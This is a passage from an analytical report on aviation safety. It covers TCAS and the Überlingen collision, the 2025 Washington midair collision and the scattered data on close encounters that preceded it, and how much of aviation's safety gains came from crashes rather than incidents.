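- At least four seconds remained before the calculated collision.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in altitude, in the direction that suited the new orders.
- The new orders would produce a larger gap than the old ones, and one of more than 100 feet.

Eight seconds before the collision, the aircraft were descending at almost the same rate and were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude. TCAS therefore never reversed its orders. The designers had set conditions on reversals to prevent frequent ones, which would have made pilots trust the system less. But these conditions could also block a reversal when two aircraft descended together with neither clearly above the other. SKYbrary notes that a later version of TCAS, now compulsory in Europe, allows reversals in cases like the Japanese one.

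### What people could have changed in 516 days

The Swiss air traffic company, Skyguide, had also received a warning. In May 2001 the same Zurich controller had let two aircraft come closer than the rules allowed, partly by misjudging the distance needed. Swiss investigators found that the lack of a second controller had made the situation worse. The company added a distance scale to its radar screens but continued to let one controller work alone at night. The distance scale was also unavailable on the night of the collision.

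Skyguide had published a new safety policy in October 2001 and was still putting it into practice when the aircraft collided. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide afterwards accepted the main criticism, that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly. Keeping a second controller at work would have been the easiest fix to make in time, because it needed no new technology or international agreement, though it would have cost money and made night shifts less comfortable.

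Changing the international rule would have taken longer, but investigators could ask for the change before finishing their work. On October 1, 2002, three months after the collision and well over a year before its final report, the BFU asked ICAO to make TCAS orders binding. If Japan's investigators had made the same request with their interim report, ICAO would have had 374 days to act before the collision. ICAO later amended its rules to tell pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller's instruction conflicts with it.

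It is less certain that an earlier amendment would have saved the people at Überlingen. The Tupolev's manual already prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, but it also described controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions. A clear ICAO rule might have led the airline to remove that contradiction. The pilots would still have needed practice in obeying TCAS rather than a controller when they had only seconds to decide. The 757's crew had practised responding to TCAS orders in a simulator, but the simulators available to the Tupolev's crew lacked TCAS.

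## The 2025 Washington midair collision and the data that preceded it

The warnings before the Washington collision of January 29, 2025, were more scattered than those before the Paris and Überlingen crashes, each of which followed one dramatic event that investigators could study in depth. The Washington warnings were a 2013 near miss in almost the same place, occasional reports from pilots and controllers, and thousands of radar records of helicopters and airliners passing close to each other. The FAA and the airlines each held some of this evidence, but nobody put it together until after the collision, which killed 67 people.

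### A route 75 feet below the approach path

Helicopter Route 4 ran along the east bank of the Potomac, across from Reagan National Airport, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. Airliners landing on runway 33 crossed the same bank. According to NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the accident, an airliner on the normal three-degree path would pass about 75 feet above a helicopter flying at 200 feet over the shoreline. The gap was smaller farther out over the river, where the airliner was lower, and the route chart set no limit on how far from the bank a helicopter could fly.

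Ordinary errors could use up those 75 feet. The permitted errors in a helicopter's altimeter could add up to more than 100 feet, and Army and FAA standards allowed pilots to stray 100 feet from their intended altitude. The FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters away from airliners, but three pilots from the Army battalion that used it told investigators they had assumed the route provided that separation.

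Safety on Route 4 depended mainly on pilots seeing and avoiding other aircraft. Around Reagan National, controllers normally have to keep an airliner and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Under visual separation, one pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it, and there is no minimum distance. Controllers relied on this heavily because keeping the standard distances would have meant holding helicopters back and sending some airliners around for another approach.

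On the night of the collision, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was approaching runway 1 from the south. One controller was handling both airliners and helicopters. He asked the jet's crew to circle to runway 33 instead, a common way of making room for departures. Only 5% to 7% of airliners arriving from the south used runway 33, and some Army pilots had never encountered one landing there.

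An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south towards Route 4 for a pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the crew about the jet, but radio interference blocked the word "circling". The instructor replied almost at once that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation. The NTSB concluded that he was probably looking at the wrong aircraft in a cluster of airliners' lights.

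About 20 seconds before the collision, with an alert sounding in the tower, the controller asked the helicopter crew again whether they could see the jet. They said they could, but a blocked transmission kept them from hearing the instruction to pass behind it. The same type of alert is audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour, and a tower supervisor testified that about half of such alerts called for no action, as The Air Current reported. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its pilots of traffic but did not tell them to climb or descend, because it suppresses those instructions below 900 feet to prevent needless ones.

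The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew would have believed they were within the 200-foot limit. Even at exactly 200 feet, they would have passed less than 80 feet beneath the jet.

### What the 15,214 events were

On March 11, 2025, the NTSB reported 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In each one, the two aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. ASIAS supplied the counts, which came from radar, as the final report makes clear, although FlightGlobal quoted Homendy as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time.

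The larger figure is not a count of near misses, because a helicopter flying correctly at 200 feet would add to it whenever an airliner below 600 feet passed within a mile. Radar data also cannot show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight, so many of these events may have been legal and uneventful. In total, the events amounted to 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in the period, and 96% of them involved an arriving airliner.

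The count of 85 would leave out a helicopter 250 feet directly beneath a jet but include two aircraft at the same height and 1,400 feet apart, so it is not simply a count of the closest events. ASIAS separately counted 210 events in which the aircraft were within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically, which would include the first case but not the second. The 85 events were about 0.009% of take-offs and landings (the final report gives 0.004%, which does not match its own totals). Airline pilots also happened to file 85 voluntary reports of near misses with helicopters around the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, but that is a separate count.

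Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that early and later estimates of close encounters had conflicted. Price led a group that the NTSB set up to sort out the data. The estimates conflicted because the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, so each system counted something different. The final report kept the earlier counts of 15,214 and 85 but reported them alongside other counts.

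Radar gave an average of 390 events a month by the one-mile definition. Another FAA radar system gave 65.6 a month within 1,000 feet and 5.6 a month within 500 feet, but only for helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 between January 2018 and February 2025. (That is 86 months, though the averages imply only about 62 months of data.)

Counts of collision-avoidance orders had a similar problem. Airlines' flight data showed 1.6 orders a month triggered by helicopters, while ground receivers picked up 15.3 a month triggered by any kind of aircraft within ten nautical miles. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 orders the receivers picked up, and 56 of those were helicopters, or about 2.3 a month. Most of the apparent conflict therefore disappears when both figures count only helicopters.

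### Who held the data

| Data | Who could see it | Count near the airport | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | The airline and ASIAS | 85 near misses with helicopters, 2020–2024 | Airlines, the FAA and the pilots' union reviewed reports but noticed no raised risk |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | The FAA and ASIAS | 26 near misses with helicopters, 2011–2023 | The FAA and the controllers' union reviewed trends but noticed no raised risk |
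| Controllers' mandatory reports | The FAA and ASIAS | 90 near misses with helicopters, 2013–2024 | The FAA looked for trends across the whole system |
| FAA database of near midair collisions | Anyone until 2021, then the FAA | 30 events of all kinds, 1987–2021 | Inspectors rated the risk, and called three events critical |
| ASRS reports | Anyone | 33 near misses with helicopters, 1988–2024 | NASA published them with identities removed |
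| Airlines' flight data | The airline and ASIAS | 78 collision-avoidance orders because of helicopters, 2021–2024 | ASIAS noticed some risk near bridges north and south of the airport |
| Collision-avoidance orders received on the ground | The FAA and ASIAS, or anyone for a fee | 366 orders because of any aircraft, 2023–2025 | ASIAS did not actively monitor them |
| Automated risk reports based on radar | The FAA and ASIAS | 874 of all kinds, 2022–2025 | FAA staff reviewed them and classed none as a near midair collision |
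| Radar tracks of whole flights | The FAA | 348 passes within 500 feet on Routes 1 and 4, 2018–2025 | The FAA used the system mainly to study efficiency |
| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None, 2019–2025 | There was nothing to review |

Some of the reports described events that closely resembled the later accident. One pilot landing on runway 33 told ASRS that a helicopter crew had confirmed seeing the aircraft and then apparently turned into its path. Controllers wrote about the difficulty of handling helicopters and airliners at the same time. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported passing about 300 feet above a helicopter without any warning from controllers, and suggested timing approaches to keep the two apart.

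These reports are easier to notice in hindsight. Near misses with helicopters made up about 0.5% of the 16,116 voluntary reports that airline pilots filed about the airport, and about 0.05% of the controllers' 172,518 mandatory reports. PSA considered Reagan National one of its most complex airports, but mainly because of problems on the ground. It had no access to the FAA's radar counts, and the pooled data it reviewed each month were three to six months old.

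ASIAS was better placed to notice a pattern, but its main measure, a count of collision-avoidance orders, could not reveal a danger close to the runway because airliners receive no such orders below 900 feet. Aircraft do receive milder traffic warnings at lower heights, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport were not set up to save them for analysis.

Military helicopters made 79% of helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the crash. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights went above the altitude limit at least once. The Army did not know this because it had no flight-data monitoring programme. Pentagon policy required one, but an Army official testified that the Pentagon had declined to pay for it. An earlier Army attempt in the mid-2010s had stalled during procurement.

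The Army's pilots were not reporting near misses either. The brigade's safety manager testified that its pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Fear doesn't seem to be the reason, as it was for Danish controllers in the 1990s, because Army pilots told investigators they were comfortable raising concerns. The NTSB did not establish the reason and asked the Army to survey its pilots. Staffing may have been a factor, since until shortly before the accident the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half of his time on flight safety.

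Helicopter crews also had no reliable way to learn that they had flown too close to an airliner. When a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an avoidance order in an airliner's system, only the airliner's crew hears it. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. One operator that did find out changed its procedures.

### The controllers who wanted to move the route

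Controllers in the airport's tower understood the danger best. In 2013, a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided close to the site of the later accident. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes a near miss within 200 feet that made an airliner abandon its landing and led controllers to form a helicopter working group.

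The group proposed moving Route 4 or removing the section beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. According to Homendy, members recalled that senior FAA managers never explained why nothing happened. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its charting rules used that word only for places on the ground.

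FAA rules also required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not show the NTSB any record of one for Washington. The manager of the regional control centre told investigators that a 2023 request to reduce the number of arrivals per hour had not been passed to higher levels because it was "too political".

A former FAA safety specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the tower "look bad", and that she suffered retaliation for raising concerns. But controllers who still worked there said they felt comfortable reporting.

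### The probable cause and the FAA's defence

The NTSB adopted its findings on January 27, 2026. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, it first blames the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to review routes and available data regularly, and failing to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also blames the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow".

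The NTSB named other causes too. The helicopter crew did not keep effective visual separation, and the overloaded tower team gave inadequate warnings. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Contributing factors included poor data sharing among the FAA, aircraft operators and others.

The FAA's main defence was that its analyses had not shown the airport to be an outlier. The data give this some support. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 collision-avoidance orders per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, which put the airport 114th of 257. But the analyses combined all the traffic at each airport without examining helicopters separately. The rate of orders also left out encounters in the 900-foot blind spot, so an airport could look safer than average while helicopters were passing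 just below its landing aircraft. The acting deputy head of the FAA's air traffic organisation conceded at the NTSB's hearing that its monitoring had missed the risk.

### Why nobody moved the route in time

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in March 2025 that the data had been there but nobody had analysed it properly. This is true of the radar tracks. After the crash, FAA analysts used them to map where helicopters and airliners most often came close, which they could have done years earlier, and the accident site was one of the places that stood out.

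In other cases people did examine the reports, but one event at a time. FAA reviewers read the 874 automated risk reports largely to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and they did not normally search for voluntary reports about the same events. If a helicopter pilot had accepted visual separation, even a very close pass might break no rule. Reviewers could therefore approve hundreds of events individually without asking why they kept happening in the same places. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for finding common causes across many events, but it withdrew the process for revision after three months and had not adopted it nationwide by the time of the final report.

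The tower's controllers had noticed the pattern and knew what to do about it, but they had no power to change the route. Their lack of authority was probably the most serious failure, because better analysis alone would not have fixed it. The FAA removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts 44 days after the collision, so the change was possible, although police and medical helicopters then needed another way past the airport.

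The lack of analysis may still have weakened the controllers' case. They relied on a near miss and their own experience, while the FAA's statistics made the airport look ordinary. A map of close passes beside the runway would have been harder to dismiss, though it might not have persuaded managers who had already heard the same warning from their own staff.

### The response since the collision

The FAA restricted helicopters immediately after the crash and removed a section of Route 4 in March 2025. It also banned the use of runway 33 during the limited helicopter flights it still allowed. The NTSB judged that these steps went further than its urgent recommendation. FLYING Magazine's *FAA Bars ‘Nonessential’ Helicopters at Reagan Airport, Deploys AI for More Analysis* describes a permanent ban on nonessential helicopter flights. In January 2026 the FAA told the NTSB that it had removed Routes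 4 and 6 entirely and adjusted others.

Conflicts continued after these changes. On May 1, 2025, a Black Hawk landing at the Pentagon and a Republic Airways flight came closer together than the rules allow, according to FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*.

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in its final report, 33 of them to the FAA. One was to define close encounters objectively and create a public database of them, which would prevent another dispute over the counts. In July 2026, Homendy said the country was "no closer today" to fixing many of the safety gaps, as quoted in WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026).

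In September the NTSB classed 11 of the FAA's 33 responses as unacceptable. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, describes one of the main disputes, which is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB wants aircraft to carry it wherever they already have to broadcast their own position. Its simulations suggest that ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the alert they got.

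The NTSB had urged the FAA to require this equipment as early as 2008. Congress told the agency in 2012 to start writing a rule, then cancelled the instruction in 2018. An FAA official supported a requirement at the 2025 hearing, but by September 2026 the agency had not told the NTSB whether it would pursue one. By then, the FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in four other cities and was working on six more.

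At Congress's request, a National Academies committee published a study in November 2026. Daleo (2026), in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*, reports that the committee found some of the old hazards still present and criticised the FAA for waiting until after a fatal accident to act fully on the 2013 near miss and the later data.

Some basic problems remain. According to the helicopter chart, controllers will assign pilots an altitude, but the tower's controllers assigned none over four days that month, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). The committee had found the same omission in recordings from the night of the collision. The FAA had also added "should" before every altitude on the chart, which in FAA usage makes them optional, but the Army's 2007 agreement with the FAA still treated them as compulsory.

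## How much of aviation's safety came from crashes and how much from incidents

The FAA had warnings about the DC-10 door and the Washington helicopter route but made the full changes only after people died. If that was the usual pattern, most of aviation's safety gains came from crashes. The dates of the improvements offer a partial check, because those made before airlines and regulators began collecting incidents systematically probably owe little to incident reports or flight data.

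### The fall in risk since 1960

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures by large jets since 1959, or one for every 1.5 million. Only 31 of them happened between 2016 and 2025. The rate fell dramatically in the first decade of jet travel, when there were few flights. Airlines made 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). The rate is still falling, and Boeing puts it 60% lower in the last decade than in the one before. (Both companies leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet determined its cause.)

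A count of fatal accidents gives a crash that kills one person the same weight as one that kills everyone on board. In *Measure for Measure* (2007), the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett noted that there is no agreed alternative. He prefers to estimate the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die. His latest worldwide estimates, made with Jan Reig Torra and reported in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, include deaths from deliberate attacks.

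| Period | Death risk per boarding | Deaths per billion boardings | Drop from the period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 2,857 | – |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 1,333 | 1,524 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 769 | 564 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 | 399 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 127 | 243 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 73 | 54 |

Flying became about 39 times safer over this period. Flight-data monitoring became widespread only towards the end, since most US programmes began in the late 1990s or later and the international standard dates from 2005. Risk fell by a factor of 7.7 up to 1998–2007, and by a further factor of about 5 after that. It therefore fell by almost as large a factor during the years of widespread monitoring as in the three decades before, but 89% of the total drop in deaths per billion boardings had already happened by 1998–2007.

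The same thing happens with ASRS, which opened in 1976. Barnett's worldwide table starts too late to cover the years before that, but *Airline Safety*, an earlier study, covers US jet airlines. It put the death risk in 1977–86 at about one in 11 million flights, a quarter of the risk in the early 1970s and a tenth of the risk in the early 1960s. For 2007–15, Barnett (2015) estimated one in 56.1 million. The last column below converts these risks into deaths for a hypothetical 10 million flights with 100 people on each.

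| Period | Death risk per flight | Deaths in 10 million flights |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | 1 in 1.1 million | 909 |
| Early 1970s | 1 in 2.75 million | 364 |
| 1977–86 | 1 in 11 million | 91 |
| 2007–15 | 1 in 56.1 million | 18 |

Risk fell by a factor of 51 overall. It fell by a factor of 2.5 to 10 before ASRS, depending on how much of the improvement between the early 1970s and 1977–86 had happened by 1976, and by a factor of 5 to 20 since. The early gains look much larger when counted in deaths. They account for 545 to 818 of the 891 deaths avoided, or 61% to 92%.

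Neither measure is wrong, but the count of deaths depends heavily on the order in which the improvements came. The fivefold improvement after 1977–86 prevents 73 deaths in this example because it came last. If it had come first, when flying was more dangerous, it would have prevented about 730. The count also leaves out the growth of air travel, which makes a given cut in risk save more lives today than in 1976.

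The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. Barnett's figure for 1994–96 is one in 2.9 million, much worse than the figure for 1977–86. US flying became 19 times safer by 2007–15 if measured from 1994–96, but five times safer if measured from 1977–86. Some of the difference may be because the two studies do not cover exactly the same airlines, but the mid-1990s were also bad years for US airlines.

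### Ground-proximity warning

Crashes into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground, were for decades among the main causes of death in commercial aviation. The device that did most to prevent these crashes came from studying them. A Scandinavian Airlines aircraft crashed this way in Turkey in 1960. The engineer Don Bateman later worked with the airline on a device to warn pilots who were flying too low, according to a profile on the Norwegian blog Grams luftfartsblogg (2016). It used a radio altimeter, which measures an aircraft's height above the ground by bouncing radio waves off it.

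A few airlines had installed ground-proximity warning by the early 1970s. Studies of earlier crashes found that it could have prevented many of them, and the NTSB urged the FAA to act. The FAA published a rule requiring it on large airliners on December 24, 1974, 23 days after Flight 514 hit Mount Weather. AOPA's *Breaking the Chain* credits that crash with finally spurring the FAA to act, but the FAA had probably proposed the rule already. A letter from the NTSB (1975) traces the rule to the FAA's notice 74-32, and the next notice, 74-33, came out on October 11, before the crash (FAA, 1975). The crash may have hurried the final rule or made it harder to oppose.

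The deadline was December 1, 1975, but technical problems delayed it. All the major airlines had complied by the end of 1976, according to the FAA chronology in Aireform's *This Day in FAA History*.

The early equipment used a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, so it could detect gently rising ground but gave little warning of a cliff or steep ridge ahead. Pilots might get 15 to 30 seconds of warning, or only a few. False alarms, like those British Airways studied, also led some crews to ignore the warnings or hesitate. Britain's regulator, the CAA, had hoped the equipment would reduce terrain crashes, but later found that flying into terrain was still the largest single cause of accidents.

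The FAA extended the requirement to smaller jets in 1978 but left out turboprops, which most people thought could climb away from danger more easily. Later crash studies showed that turboprops needed the warnings too, and the FAA added them in 1992.

By then Bateman was working on a better version. It finds the aircraft's position by satellite and compares it with a stored map of the world's terrain, so it can warn of a mountain well ahead. In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 with the older equipment hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after the warning came too late, killing 159 people. The NTSB asked the FAA to examine the new system. Government researchers found that it could have prevented 95% to 100% of the terrain crashes they studied from 1985 to 1995, according to the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000). The FAA required it on new aircraft from 2002 and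 on existing ones by March 2005. Potter (2006) reported in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* that no US-registered aeroplane with the system had ever crashed into terrain.

One ASRS report shows how the reporting system could have helped Flight 514. In 2004 the crew of a de Havilland Dash 8 were approaching Hayden, Colorado, at night and in cloud. They misread the chart and started descending towards 10,000 feet long before the approach procedure began. At 11,500 feet the terrain warning sounded, and they climbed until it stopped.

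In North America and Western Europe, large Western-built jets crashed into terrain about once in every 830,000 flights between 1965 and 1974. Between 1995 and 2002, AOPA reports, the rate was once in every 91 million flights, about 110 times lower. The terrain-map system can't explain most of that drop, since it was new and the US deadline was still years away. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* credits the older warnings, full radar coverage, and ground equipment that alerts controllers when an aircraft is too low. In the rest of the world, the rate improved only from once in a million flights to once in 1.6 million. Poorer countries often had weaker air traffic control and less money for training and equipment.

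### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

By the mid-1990s the worldwide accident rate had been flat for a decade. Bozin, a safety director at the US airlines' association, warned that if it stayed flat while traffic grew, airlines would lose nearly one aircraft a week by 2016. (By Boeing's count, they lost 81 jets in the decade from 2016 to 2025.) US airlines had also just had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, killing 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% in ten years, and that year government and industry formed CAST to pursue it.

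CAST began by studying crashes, using a method that Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described in AeroSafety World (2007). A team of experts wrote out the sequence of events in ten well-documented terrain crashes from several countries. They noted everything that people had done wrong or failed to do, including problems that the original investigators had not mentioned. They proposed fixes for each problem, 106 in all, and scored how well each fix would work. Another team then asked whether each fix was technically possible, affordable, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and whether it would need slow changes to regulations.

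CAST repeated this for landing accidents, finding 192 possible fixes, and for loss of control in flight, finding 292. It merged the best ideas into far fewer projects, including terrain-warning equipment, pilot training and standard procedures. By October 2007 it had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

CAST used a measure called "fatality risk" to decide which projects mattered most. It is the sum of the share of people on board who died in each accident, divided by the number of flights. An accident that kills everyone counts as 1, and an accident that kills 10 people out of 100 counts as 0.1. ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* gives the starting figures. Between 1987 and 2000, US airlines had 77 accidents that killed people on board or destroyed the aircraft. Together these were equivalent to 43.9 accidents that killed everyone on board, in about 118 million departures, or one per 2.7 million.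 Loss of control and terrain crashes accounted for 80% of the total, while three turbulence accidents together contributed only 0.03 of the 43.9.

CAST then estimated how much of this past risk each project would have removed. Suppose, to simplify, that experts think a new warning would have had a 60% chance of preventing a crash that killed everyone. If half of all aircraft have the warning by 2007, the project removes 0.3 of a planeload. CAST added up these estimates and concluded that its projects had removed 73% of the risk by the autumn of 2007. The figure therefore depends on experts' judgements about crashes that had already happened.

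The better-known figure is an 83% fall in US fatality risk between 1998 and 2008. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives this figure without showing the calculation, and attributes the fall to CAST, new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". An 83% fall from the 1987–2000 risk would mean the equivalent of one full planeload of people killed in about 16 million flights.

Later figures from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) support a fall of roughly that size. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents that add up to 13.9 planeloads, or 0.6 a year. That is 81% lower than the 3.1 a year in 1987–2000, before adjusting for changes in traffic. The number of accidents per year fell by only about half, so the remaining accidents were much less deadly on average, as one would expect if the worst kinds of crash had become rare.

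CAST probably did not cause the whole fall in fatal accidents. According to *Safer Skies*, from the pilots' union ALPA, US airlines had 5.3 fatal accidents a year in the baseline years of 1994 to 1996. They had fewer than two a year after 1997. But the first group of experts did not report until November 1998, and existing aircraft were not required to have the new terrain warnings until 2005. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come before CAST's projects could have had much effect. Chance and safety measures already under way may have contributed.

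CAST had always intended to move on to incidents, and first did so in its study of runway incursions. CAST also asked its analysts to find ways to spot risks in incident data before they caused a crash. Pooled data from ASIAS made this much easier from about 2008. By 2018 CAST had adopted more than 100 safety measures, and the most recent 22 were based on ASIAS data. Two of these reduced false terrain warnings, which had led pilots to ignore the equipment.

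The 83% fall was over by then, so pooled incident data can have contributed very little to it. CAST set a new goal of halving the risk again between 2010 and 2025, but success is hard to judge because losses are now so rare that one crash can change the result. At Barnett's estimate for 2007–15, an industry with 10 million flights a year would lose one full planeload about every five or six years, and the Washington collision alone counts as one.

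### Safety gains by origin

The table sorts some major improvements by what seems to have done most to bring them about.

| Safety gain | Main origin | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude limits in approach clearances | Crash of Flight 514 | United's near miss and TWA's letter to the FAA |
| Better DC-10 door locks and stronger wide-body floors | Crash of Flight 981 | The loss of a door near Windsor, and the NTSB's recommendations |
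| International rule to follow TCAS over a controller | Crash at Überlingen | The Japanese near miss |
| Ground-proximity warning | Several crashes | The radio altimeter |
| Terrain maps in warning systems | Crashes, including Cali | Satellite navigation and digital maps |
| Las Vegas controllers' minimum altitudes | Two incident reports | – |
| Redesigned fuel systems on the A340 and A380 | Incident on an A340 | Engineering analysis |
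| Fewer false terrain warnings | Pooled incident data | Equipment that came from crashes |
| Flight-envelope protection | Engineering | Loss-of-control crashes showed the need |
| Electronic displays and navigation computers | New technology | Safety was one aim among several |
| Crew resource management | Mixed | Crashes, NASA research and ASRS reports |

Many of the largest safety improvements came from crashes, and those that came mainly from incidents tend to be narrower. This pattern may partly reflect how people keep records. A crash produces a public report that others can cite for decades, while an airline may quietly change a procedure after a bad month of flight data. Engineering is probably underrepresented too, because faults that engineers find in testing never reach the accident statistics.

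Airbus credits technology with much of aviation's improved safety. It divides jets into four generations, which had 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights in their latest ten-year averages. The averages for the older generations date from the end of their main years of service. The third generation brought electronic displays and navigation computers, and had 87% fewer fatal terrain crashes per flight than the second. The fourth brought flight-envelope protection, in which computers stop pilots from taking the aircraft beyond safe limits. Its rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 91% lower than the third generation's.

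Airbus has an interest in this argument, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Newer jets have also flown mostly in later years, with better-trained crews and better air traffic control. Boeing's figures show a similar pattern within the 737 family. The rate of fatal accidents that destroyed the aircraft was 0.87 per million departures for the first 737s, 0.27 for the 737-300 to -500 and 0.08 for the 737-600 to -900. Some of that improvement must have come from the aircraft, but the figures can't show how much. Part of the improvement Airbus credits to third-generation technology came from terrain warning, which was developed in response to crashes.

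### Why the credit cannot be divided cleanly

Several changes came at almost the same time. ASRS opened in April 1976, and the last major US airlines had installed ground-proximity warning systems by the end of that year. Newer jets were replacing older ones, and airlines were about to start training crews to work together better. The risk on US jets fell by a factor of four between the early 1970s and 1977–86, but nobody ran a comparison that could separate the effects of these changes.

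Prevented crashes also leave little evidence. Terrain warnings leave more than usual because the equipment sounds an alarm and the crew can describe what they did next. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the manufacturer, Honeywell, documented 20 cases in the first five years in which the terrain-map system saved an airliner. Some of those crews might still have noticed the mountain in time without the alarm. If an airport redesigns a steep approach because of flight data, nobody can say which later flight would otherwise have crashed.

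Crashes and incidents also often contributed to the same change in different ways. Incidents had already revealed the hazards behind the first three changes in the table, but it took a crash to bring about each change. In other cases, a crash led to a remedy and incidents then led to improvements in it, as with false terrain warnings. The crash of Flight 514 led to the creation of ASRS, so one could credit that crash with part of everything the system has achieved since.

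The dates do set an upper limit on how much incident reporting and flight data could have contributed in the United States. If they caused every improvement after ASRS opened, they would account for 8% to 39% of the deaths avoided in the example of 10 million flights. Their share would be larger, roughly 40% to 75%, if improvement is measured by how many times the risk halved. The overall 51-fold fall in risk is about 5.7 halvings, and between 2.4 and 4.4 of those came after ASRS opened.

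The true shares must be well below these upper limits, because terrain warnings, newer aircraft and CAST's early crash-based projects also improved safety in those years. No similar lower limit can be set, because although incidents clearly led to individual fixes, nobody has shown how much those fixes lowered the rate of fatal accidents. Incidents could therefore account for anything from a very small share to perhaps half of the proportional improvement, and probably for a much smaller share of the deaths avoided. They have probably mattered more since about 2008, when US airlines had few fatal crashes left to study and CAST was basing its new projects on pooled data.

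## Whether near misses predict crashes and whether airlines learn from them

The dates of aviation's safety gains leave open how closely incidents and crashes are related. If the two have the same causes, airlines can prevent crashes by working on incidents, which are far more common. An influential version of this idea comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich estimated that of every 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. (Aviation would call most of the 330 incidents.)

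If luck alone determines how badly each event ends, halving the 330 should also halve the major injuries. People in many industries later applied the ratio more loosely, to all the accidents at a workplace rather than only similar ones, and assumed that fewer small events of any kind would mean fewer disasters.

The main objection is that small events and disasters can have different causes. Suppose an airline has 300 incidents a year of a common kind, which leads to a crash once in 100,000 times, and 30 of a rarer kind, which leads to a crash once in 3,000 times. The rarer kind makes up 9% of the incidents but 77% of the crash risk. Halving the common kind would cut incidents by 45% but the risk by only 12%, while halving the rarer kind would cut incidents by less than 5% but the risk by 38%. An airline that judged itself by its total number of incidents would therefore choose to reduce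 the common kind, even though halving the rarer kind would lower the risk more.

Some errors are too common to predict much by themselves. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, quoted in *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), says crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of airline flights.

### Nonfatal events and the risk of death

In 1996 the FAA compared major US airlines using counts of accidents and incidents, without saying which accidents were fatal. Such comparisons rest on reasoning much like Heinrich's. Whether an event becomes fatal depends partly on luck, and there are many more events than fatal accidents to count.

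Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested this in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each major US jet airline, they calculated the rate of nonfatal events between January 1990 and March 1996, and the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. They then calculated the correlation between the two, where 1 would mean that they rose together perfectly and 0 would mean no relationship.

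| Nonfatal events counted | Correlation with death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

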